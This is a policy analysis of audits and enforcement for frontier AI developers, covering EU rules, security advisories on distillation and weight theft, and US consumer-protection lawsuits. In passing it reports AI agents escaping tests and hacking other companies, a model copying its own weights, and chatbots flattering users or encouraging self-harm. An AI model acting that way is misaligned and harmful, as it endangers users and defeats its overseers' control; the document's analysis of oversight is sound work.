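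Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act did not cover an unreleased model when it attacked someone. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers risks arising from development, and that the Code applies to a model's whole life, including the period before release. This reply seems fairly strong if the company later sells the model in Europe, but weaker if it only ever uses the model internally.

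By early December, the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine against a frontier developer. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 10 and was testing both, but the testing doesn't appear to have been a formal Article 92 evaluation.

Staffing may limit how often the AI Office can use its powers, especially those that require technical expertise, such as inspecting model weights. The Code's drafters wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

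### Neither a yearly audit nor a product certificate

The EU has postponed the AI Act's conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These assessments check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Providers may assess many of these systems themselves, but an outside body must assess others.

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave these dates and announced that enforcement for general-purpose models was about to begin. If a company builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, the high-risk rules for the tool don't apply until December 2027, but OpenAI's duties for the underlying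 model apply now.

| Procedure | Who examines | What they examine | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois audit | An auditor hired by the developer | Whether the developer followed its framework and several legal duties | Every year, from 2028 |
| Outside evaluation under the EU Code | Evaluators engaged by the developer | The systemic risks of a model | For each new model, unless an exception applies |
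| AI Office evaluation | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | A model's systemic risks or the developer's compliance | When the AI Office decides, since August 2026 |
| EU conformity assessment | The provider or, for some systems, an outside body | A high-risk AI system | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The AI Office could test a model and check the developer's compliance, but the law doesn't require it to examine any company on a regular schedule.

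### Yearly audits of online platforms

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance with the law, including its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks such as threats to elections. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The company gives the Commission the full report and publishes a redacted version.

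Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work: EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist in AI governance, audited Wikipedia. Many of the overall opinions were negative, which is some evidence that auditors will criticize a company that pays them.

But the opinions are hard to interpret. Under the Commission's audit rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that met 49 of 50 duties would get the same opinion as one that met none. Illinois's test of "substantial" compliance has the opposite weakness, since it could let a company pass despite one serious failure.

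Researchers and civil society groups also criticized auditors for giving no conclusion, in several cases, on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones readers most wanted to know about. The law left important terms vague, so auditors relied partly on benchmarks that the platforms had helped define, and readers couldn't easily compare platforms. Auditors found it easier to confirm that a company had a process for assessing risks than to judge whether the process made users safer.

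Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, before the law took effect, that platforms might capture the auditors they paid. The negative opinions are some evidence against this, but a platform can still influence an audit by helping to define the benchmarks, even if the auditor applies them strictly. The same problem could arise in Illinois, because developers there write their own frameworks.

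## Cybersecurity advisories and the security part of an audit

Auditors of online platforms often had to work with vague criteria that the platforms had helped define. Auditors of a frontier developer's security have more specific guidance, because government agencies have long published detailed advice on defending computer systems. Little of this advice is binding, but it can change what a court, a customer or an auditor expects of a company.

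### What an advisory is and who issues it

A cybersecurity advisory describes a threat and recommends defenses. In the United States, advisories come mainly from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Foreign agencies often join them, since attackers use the same methods in many countries. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) covers a typical case from April, in which CISA and partners in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were spying through hijacked home and small-office devices.

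Cybersecurity advisories usually give practical advice. In an earlier advisory on intrusions into telecommunications, transport and military networks, CISA and its partners recommended fixing flaws that attackers already exploit, collecting logs in one place, and securing the equipment that connects a network to the internet.

An advisory is normally not binding, because the agencies that issue it aren't exercising rulemaking power. Congress has not given CISA general authority to tell private companies how to secure their computers. CISA can issue binding directives to most civilian federal agencies, and other regulators set security rules for industries such as banking, but those directives and rules are separate from advisories and have their own legal basis.

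Some readers of a notice may still have to act on it. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA aimed its guidance mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that they faced a January 1 deadline, a month later, under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms. A business with no connection to those networks, such as a bookshop, could ignore the guidance.

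### How an advisory gains legal weight

Advisories can serve in court as evidence of what a careful company would have known. Suppose that in March CISA warns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a common file-transfer program and explains the fix, which takes a day. In June, thieves use the flaw to copy 50,000 users' conversations from an AI developer. The users' lawyers would cite the advisory to show that the company could have foreseen the theft and easily prevented it. The company might reply that it had other protections in place, or that the fix would have broken something important. The advisory wouldn't settle the case, but it would make it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have known about the risk.

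A contract can turn the same advice into a duty. A hospital might require its AI supplier to apply the fixes in any CISA advisory within 14 days. A supplier that took 20 days would break the contract even if no attacker noticed the flaw. Governments can do this on a larger scale by refusing to buy products that don't follow their guidance.

The most direct way for a cybersecurity advisory to become binding on a frontier developer is through the company's own framework. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a large developer that promises in its framework to implement a particular NSA guide makes that guide enforceable against itself.

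An auditor can also use an advisory as a benchmark. In a compliance audit, this makes sense only if the framework or the law refers to the advisory. An auditor assessing adequacy has more freedom, but should name the version in advance, because agencies revise their advice, and explain why it fits, because they write much of it for ordinary businesses.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

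On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory specifically for AI developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might send the stronger model a million programming problems, record the answers, and train its own model to answer similarly. The company doesn't need the stronger model's weights. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its use on a massive scale in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

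They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

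According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. They went through cloud providers, services that resell access to several models, and a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

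White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had made a similar accusation in an April memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but without the September advisory's company-by-company detail. Developers had also published their own figures. Lawfare reports that in February Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so someone reviewing accounts one at a time might notice nothing unusual.

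No court has tested the advisory's accusations, and at least one detail looks wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025. The error doesn't undermine the general charge, which the developers' own figures support, but an auditor should treat the advisory as a guide to what to look for, not as established fact.

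### Which recommendations an auditor could check

The agencies recommended that developers detect suspicious use, change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with other companies.

Detection is the easiest part to audit. The advisory names specific warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. An auditor could check that the developer monitors each of these and read the records of past alerts. A mock campaign would be a better test. With the agreement of a few senior managers, the auditor could open 200 accounts through different resellers, send 100,000 programming questions, and see how many accounts the security team links together and how long that takes. The agencies set no passing score, so the auditor would have to decide whether linking 120 of the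 200 accounts in a week was good enough.

Changing the answers is harder to judge. The agencies want developers to alter responses "subtly", so that the distiller trains on worse data without noticing. But honest customers may get the worse answers too. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. If the detector catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it flags 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. About 92 percent of the accounts receiving worse answers would then belong to honest customers. An auditor could and should measure this error rate, because customers can't measure it themselves.

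The same defense could also spoil a safety evaluation. An outside tester who opens a new account and sends thousands of difficult questions looks a lot like a distiller. If the developer's system quietly weakened the answers, the tester might badly underestimate the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Auditors should ask for accounts that are exempt from altered responses, and compare a sample of the answers with those from a copy of the model without the defense.

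An auditor can confirm that a developer has agreed to share intelligence and has sent warnings to other companies, but this doesn't show whether the sharing works. For example, if a campaign splits its requests evenly among three developers, only someone with records from all three can tell whether they could have spotted it together.

None of this falls clearly within the audit that Illinois will require. The state laws require developers to address the unauthorized transfer of weights, but distillation doesn't transfer weights. A developer could ignore all three recommendations and still pass the audit, unless its own framework committed to following them. An adequacy assessment should probably cover distillation too, because a company that distills a model may reproduce some of its dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

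### Agency guidance on securing AI systems and data

Agencies also publish guidance on AI security that isn't tied to a particular attacker. In April 2024 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely. They advised organizations to keep model weights in a protected vault or a separate, tightly restricted part of the network, to harden the interfaces that software uses to access the weights, and to turn off unneeded hardware connections. They wrote the guidance for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else, but this advice applies at least as much to the company that built the model.

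In May 2025 most of the same agencies published guidance on the data that AI systems learn from and use. An attacker who can alter training data may be able to give a model a hidden flaw without touching its weights. The agencies recommended recording where data came from, controlling who can change it, and using checksums and digital signatures to detect tampering. A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it no longer matches if someone changes even one sentence.

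An auditor could turn much of this into simple tests. For instance, the auditor could recompute the checksums of 500 randomly chosen training files and compare them with the checksums the developer recorded when it approved the files. A match would show that nobody had altered those files since, though the data might have been poisoned before the developer received it.

### Why a safety audit includes a security audit

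The frontier laws put weight security in the same framework as tests for biological weapons because stolen weights come without the developer's safeguards. California's term "unreleased" weights would include those of a model that millions of people use through a website, as long as the company hasn't published the weights. California's law covers modification and transfer of the weights, by insiders as well as outsiders.

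The EU's Code of Practice gives an auditor a clearer starting point. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must define a security goal naming the kinds of attackers they intend to keep out. At a minimum, the goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a government, and insiders. The Code counts a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat. State-backed attackers aren't part of the minimum, but a developer must include any other attackers it expects. After the accusations of September, a leading developer that left out state-backed attackers would need to explain why.

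Companies already buy several kinds of security assurance, and a developer may point to these when someone asks how secure its model weights are. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's security controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break into its systems.

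| Check | What it shows | What it may leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 report | Whether the company's controls had a suitable design on one date (Type 1) or also worked over a period of months (Type 2) | Systems outside the boundary the company chose, such as a research cluster |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Whether the company assesses its security risks and manages them in an orderly way | Whether its controls would stop a well-funded thief |
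| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers could get in within the agreed time and rules | Anything the rules exclude, often including bribery or threats against staff |
| Weight-security audit | Whether particular kinds of attackers could copy or alter the weights | Attack methods that nobody on the audit team has thought of |

These checks are useful, and an auditor would have good reason to worry about a developer that had none of them. They also cover insiders to some extent, for example by requiring companies to screen new employees and revoke access when people leave. But they aren't designed to protect a single asset that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, identified 38 ways to attack model weights and proposed five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should defeat. This framework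 is closer to what a frontier auditor needs than a certificate that treats weights like any other confidential file.

A SOC 2 audit and an audit of weight security can reach different conclusions about insider access. Suppose 300 researchers can copy a model's weights, and a manager properly approved each one's access. A SOC 2 auditor testing whether the company approves access before granting it would find no fault. Someone auditing weight security would ask why 300 people need to be able to copy the weights, when most could run experiments through software that doesn't allow copying. That auditor might recommend requiring a second person's approval to export the weights, then test the control by trying to export them without it.

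The size of the weights file also gives the defender an advantage that ordinary checks rarely measure. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits all traffic leaving the protected network to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. An auditor can test the limit by trying to send out a harmless file of the same size. The limit would not stop distillation, though, because a billion tokens of text take up only about four gigabytes and leave the company as ordinary answers to customers.

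AI agents that write and install software inside the company pose a newer problem, because they may have wider permissions than most employees and they work around the clock. A penetration tester who starts from an ordinary employee's account wouldn't learn what such an agent could do. The auditor should ask for a list of every agent's permissions and have a test agent try to reach the model weights.

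Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers under controlled terms. That makes it hard for a developer to argue that no outsider could safely examine how it secures its model weights. Publishing the results is riskier, but the developer can usually fix a weakness before the auditor describes it publicly.

### When the government wants a weakness kept quiet

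Fixing the weakness first is much harder when it lies in mathematics that much of the internet relies on. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings don't affect the new post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

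Here, unlike with an advisory, AI developers warned the government. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office (ONCD) then passed on part of the warning. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, published on December 2, disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the NSA didn't identify the affected systems. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the call to upgrade.

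The government may also have asked the companies to pause research, as well as to stay silent. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and adds that it's unclear whether every company complied. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause, and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has pushed back on the story.

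There is a good case for some secrecy. VandeHei reports that the companies haven't broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China might steal the work. Securing the researchers' notes would achieve little unless the weights of the model that made the discovery were also secure, because a thief could use the model to work on the same problem.

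Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people who don't know which algorithms are affected may rush their upgrades, which is expensive and can take important systems offline. The companies themselves, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### What an auditor could publish about it

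The two companies made several claims that an auditor could check. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Access is the simplest to verify and report on. The auditor could read the access records and publish that, say, 14 people had opened the files, all with permission, without revealing anything about the mathematics. Promptness is harder to report on because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The auditor could perhaps publish the number of days between each discovery and the report to the government, but readers couldn't compare that number with anything they know.

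The safeguards would be the hardest part to audit. A tester has to know a secret weakness to check whether a model reveals it, and otherwise might mistake a harmful answer for harmless algebra. The auditor would therefore need at least one cryptographer whom the company, and probably the government, trusted with the secret, and that person could not explain the test publicly. Soghoian understands that those who know about the findings are already sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke out. An auditor under the same conditions would have a strong reason not to quarrel with the people who control access.

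Even a careful redaction can reveal too much. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. He inferred that the hidden discovery might be a way to break 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, without a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but readers would make similar guesses about a redacted audit report. If the auditor tested a model against ten named ciphers and blacked out the result for one, readers would look at that one first. Publishing a single result for all ten would be safer but less informative.

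A developer that agreed to an NSA request would still be choosing what to withhold, because the request isn't a law. Illinois lets developers redact audit reports to protect national security, and a developer could cite that reason to redact either a dangerous discovery or an embarrassing delay in reporting one. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. An auditor might find that a developer had postponed a release because of such an intervention, but be unable to tell readers whether the company or the government made the decision.

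Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone could then check whether the secrecy was justified. But the regulator would need expert advice, and VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. If the NSA had also asked for the secrecy, it would be reviewing its own request. A few outside cryptographers with security clearances could give the regulator a more independent opinion.

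## Consumer protection enforcement, and what an audit changes

A frontier developer must be careful about what it tells the public as well as what it keeps secret. In 2026, nine states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, and a federal agency began investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the laws behind these cases requires an audit of frontier models, but an audit could give either side evidence, and a settlement could require audits.

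### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a practice as deceptive if:

- a company's statement, omission or conduct is likely to mislead consumers
- consumers who understand it that way are acting reasonably
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

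The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. It considers the overall impression a claim gives, so accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, when independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general text.

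A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company is honest about it. Suppose a developer discloses that, late in long conversations, its chatbot sometimes encourages distressed users to harm themselves. The injury is substantial, and a user in crisis can't easily avoid it. The company could point to benefits, but only those that come from leaving long conversations unchecked would count.

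Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. It can make a company change its behavior, but it usually can't fine it for a first violation. Once a company is under an FTC order, a court can fine it more than $50,000 for each breach. Every state has its own version of the law, and state attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation. Most states also let consumers sue. Many state courts follow the FTC's tests, but some statutes go further, such as Florida's, which also bans "unconscionable" practices.

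### When a safety document misleads

A developer's framework or system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks, can be a misleading statement. "Safety is core to our mission" is probably too vague to prove false, but "We test every model for dangerous medical advice before release" is a factual claim, and it is deceptive if the company skips the test and customers care about it.

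The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive since the late 1990s. In 2011 it accused Facebook of falsely telling users that it had certified the security of apps it labeled "Verified." Few consumers read a 200-page system card, so a developer could argue that a false statement in one misled nobody. That argument would be weaker if a hospital had relied on the statement when choosing a model, or if the developer had repeated it in an ad.

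Audit summaries are easy to misuse because readers tend to assume an audit covered whatever worries them. Suppose an auditor spends four weeks checking whether a developer kept the 20 promises in its framework, all about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer kept all 20, so the auditor rightly gives it a clean report. The developer then advertises its homework chatbot to parents as "independently audited for safety". But the developer's own tests show that the chatbot responds properly to 98 percent of messages about self-harm at the start of a conversation and only 80 percent after 100 messages.

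The slogan is literally true, but a parent could reasonably take it to mean that an outsider had checked whether the chatbot was safe for children. That belief could easily determine whether the child gets an account, so the ad is probably deceptive. A footnote about "catastrophic-risk framework compliance" wouldn't help much, because few parents would know what it meant. The company could instead write: "An outside auditor found that we kept our promises on risks such as biological weapons. The audit did not cover how our chatbot treats children." It should also stop using the audit in ads once a substantially different model replaces the one the auditor examined.

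An auditor can break the same law. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, promised to recheck its clients every year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The auditor in the example did its job, but it would be wise to have a contract that lets it approve any advertising that mentions its work.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

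Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the marketing of ChatGPT as safe and reliable with evidence of errors and harm. The state alleges that the free version doesn't check users' ages, that parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that ads promoting ChatGPT for complex tasks don't mention that it makes mistakes. The state also cites the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, after long conversations with ChatGPT, and a deadly shooting at Florida State University by a student who had consulted the chatbot.

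Much of Florida's case against OpenAI rests on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. One paragraph of the complaint closely follows the unfairness test, alleging that the harm is substantial, outweighs any benefit and isn't reasonably avoidable. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the suit has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was careful.

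Florida wants damages, court orders, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, so how the court counts violations may matter more than the penalty for each one. OpenAI replied that minors need significant protection and that it had put industry-leading protections in place, NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports.

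In September the state asked for something much closer to frontier regulation. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes a motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT while the case continues. The state cites attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and other targets, and argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed limits of this kind. The argument about endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because leaders can support rules for the whole industry without agreeing to stop alone.

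### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the states' consumer protection theories. Arizona alleges that OpenAI:

- made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers and the amount of human oversight
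- concealed that it used a humanlike manner and excessive agreement to make users dependent
- designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
- offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice
- failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

Some states added claims under other laws. Arkansas, for example, alleges negligence, defective design and violations of its children's privacy law, and Montana also relies on its general privacy statute. The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts particular safeguards.

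Safety testing is central to the dispute. The states accuse OpenAI of rushing its tests while leading the public to believe that they were adequate. An auditor with access to the test records could help establish whether the accusation is true, though deciding whether the tests were adequate would still require a judgment about how much testing a chatbot needs.

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. The company acknowledged that no system is perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the alleged incidents may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. That would weaken the case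 for an injunction more than the case for penalties, which punish past conduct. But the new version may not have solved the problem, since the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

### The FTC's current position

The FTC is now investigating the largest developers, after a year of taking a mixed approach to AI. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, as noted in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. That December it canceled an earlier order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.

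An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer protection violations. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each company received a roughly 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It plans to send demands to more organizations.

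The combination of topics in the subpoenas suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew about their safeguards, though a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing. A deep outside audit would make the same comparison, and the FTC could ask for any audit reports the companies already have. Anthropic has warned investors that it may face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the focus on its executives appears to support that warning. But the FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI, and people at other companies have received demands to testify.

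### The attempt to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They cite past cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity.

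The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Under this statute, "unlawful" normally means breaking some other law, so the plaintiffs would have to identify a law that forbids each practice or persuade the court that the practice is unfair.

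They also have to show that they were entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice, which may help the nonprofits. If they win, they can get an injunction or restitution, but not damages.

A judge seems unlikely to order a complete freeze, because that would halt much of an industry mainly to prevent future harm. The executives' warnings show that the companies take the danger seriously, but the warnings alone don't make the research illegal. A judge who found a violation could order something narrower, such as outside testing before each release.

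### Harms that frontier audits leave out

Most of the harm alleged in the state lawsuits falls outside the audit laws, because it involves individual people in separate incidents.

| What the states allege | Would the Illinois audit cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions or gave dangerous medical advice | Only if the developer's own framework covers these problems |
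| OpenAI misled parents about how safe ChatGPT is for teenagers | No, because the rule on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework |
| OpenAI's agents escaped from tests and hacked other companies | Partly, because the framework must explain how the developer handles critical safety incidents |

Attorneys general have tried to close this gap by asking for different audits. In December 2025, more than 40 of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional" answers from chatbots. (A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users even when they are wrong or in danger.) The attorneys general asked for independent audits for these problems, and for outside groups to be able to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval, which is more freedom than OpenAI's embedded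 assessors have.

The letter didn't create a legal duty, but it could matter in court, because a company that received it would find it hard to claim that it hadn't been warned about chatbots reinforcing delusions.

The following month, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure that called for independent audits of the risks AI products pose to children. These risks would be easier to audit than the risk of a catastrophe, because the harms are common enough to measure. An auditor could simulate 10,000 long conversations with troubled teenagers and count how many included a dangerous reply. If 10 did, the rate would be 1 in 1,000. A service with a million such conversations a week would then have about 1,000 dangerous ones, assuming that real teenagers behave like the simulated ones. Someone would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

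Other efforts extend consumer law to frontier risks. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general asserted that OpenAI's conduct may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). This may be hard to prove, because the attack was on Hugging Face and a deception claim depends on whether OpenAI misled consumers about something that mattered to them. Legislators can avoid this difficulty by specifying in a statute that consumer law applies. For example, a Connecticut law includes protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers and relies on the state's unfair trade practices act for enforcement (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

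### Audits by settlement: the Facebook test

Consumer protection cases often end in a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts binding conditions, usually without admitting fault. FTC orders on privacy and data security commonly last 20 years and require an outside assessment every two years. If OpenAI agreed to similar terms in a settlement, the FTC or a state could therefore obtain regular child-safety audits of ChatGPT without new legislation.

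Facebook's experience suggests that the wording of the order matters a great deal. The company settled the FTC's 2011 privacy case by accepting an order that required regular outside assessments, which the accounting firm PwC carried out. PwC concluded that from February 2015 to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

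But in 2014 the developer of a personality quiz had used Facebook to collect data on up to 87 million people, though only about 300,000 had taken the quiz. The developer passed much of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, in the middle of the period PwC assessed. Journalists revealed its scale to the public in 2018.

One reason for the failure is that the assessments were weaker than the word "audit" suggests. In a 2018 paper on privacy audits under FTC orders, the lawyer Megan Gray pointed out that assessors could rely heavily on what a company's managers told them. PwC was also comparing Facebook's conduct with controls that Facebook had designed. Until 2015, Facebook's rules let apps collect data about a user's friends, so an assessor who checked only compliance, and not whether the rules were adequate, had little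 reason to ask why a quiz needed data on hundreds of people who had never opened it.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The assessor must now gather and test its own evidence instead of relying primarily on management, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The changes seem to have helped. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy program. The FTC cited these findings when it proposed further restrictions on the company.

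A settlement with an AI developer should start from the 2019 approach. It should also name the risks the assessor must test, such as self-harm in long conversations, and require tests much more often than every two years, because a chatbot's underlying model could change several times in that period.

### Does an audit help a company in court?

An audit is good evidence of reasonable care only if it examined the risk in question. A thorough review of child safety would help OpenAI defend against Florida's negligence claims. It would help less against the deception claims, because a careful company can still mislead its customers. An audit of biological-weapons safeguards would help little with either defense.

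An audit can also prove what a company knew. Florida's penalties apply to willful violations, and OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer's age checks miss 30 percent of children under 13, but the developer keeps advertising the checks as reliable until September. The developer would find it very hard to claim it didn't know about the problem from March onward.

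Avoiding an audit so as not to learn of a problem gives a company limited legal protection, though its lawyers might think it safer. The company can still be liable for what it "should have known," and a court could ask why it hadn't run a test that its competitors considered routine. An audit mostly adds legal risk for a company that reads the warning and doesn't act on it.

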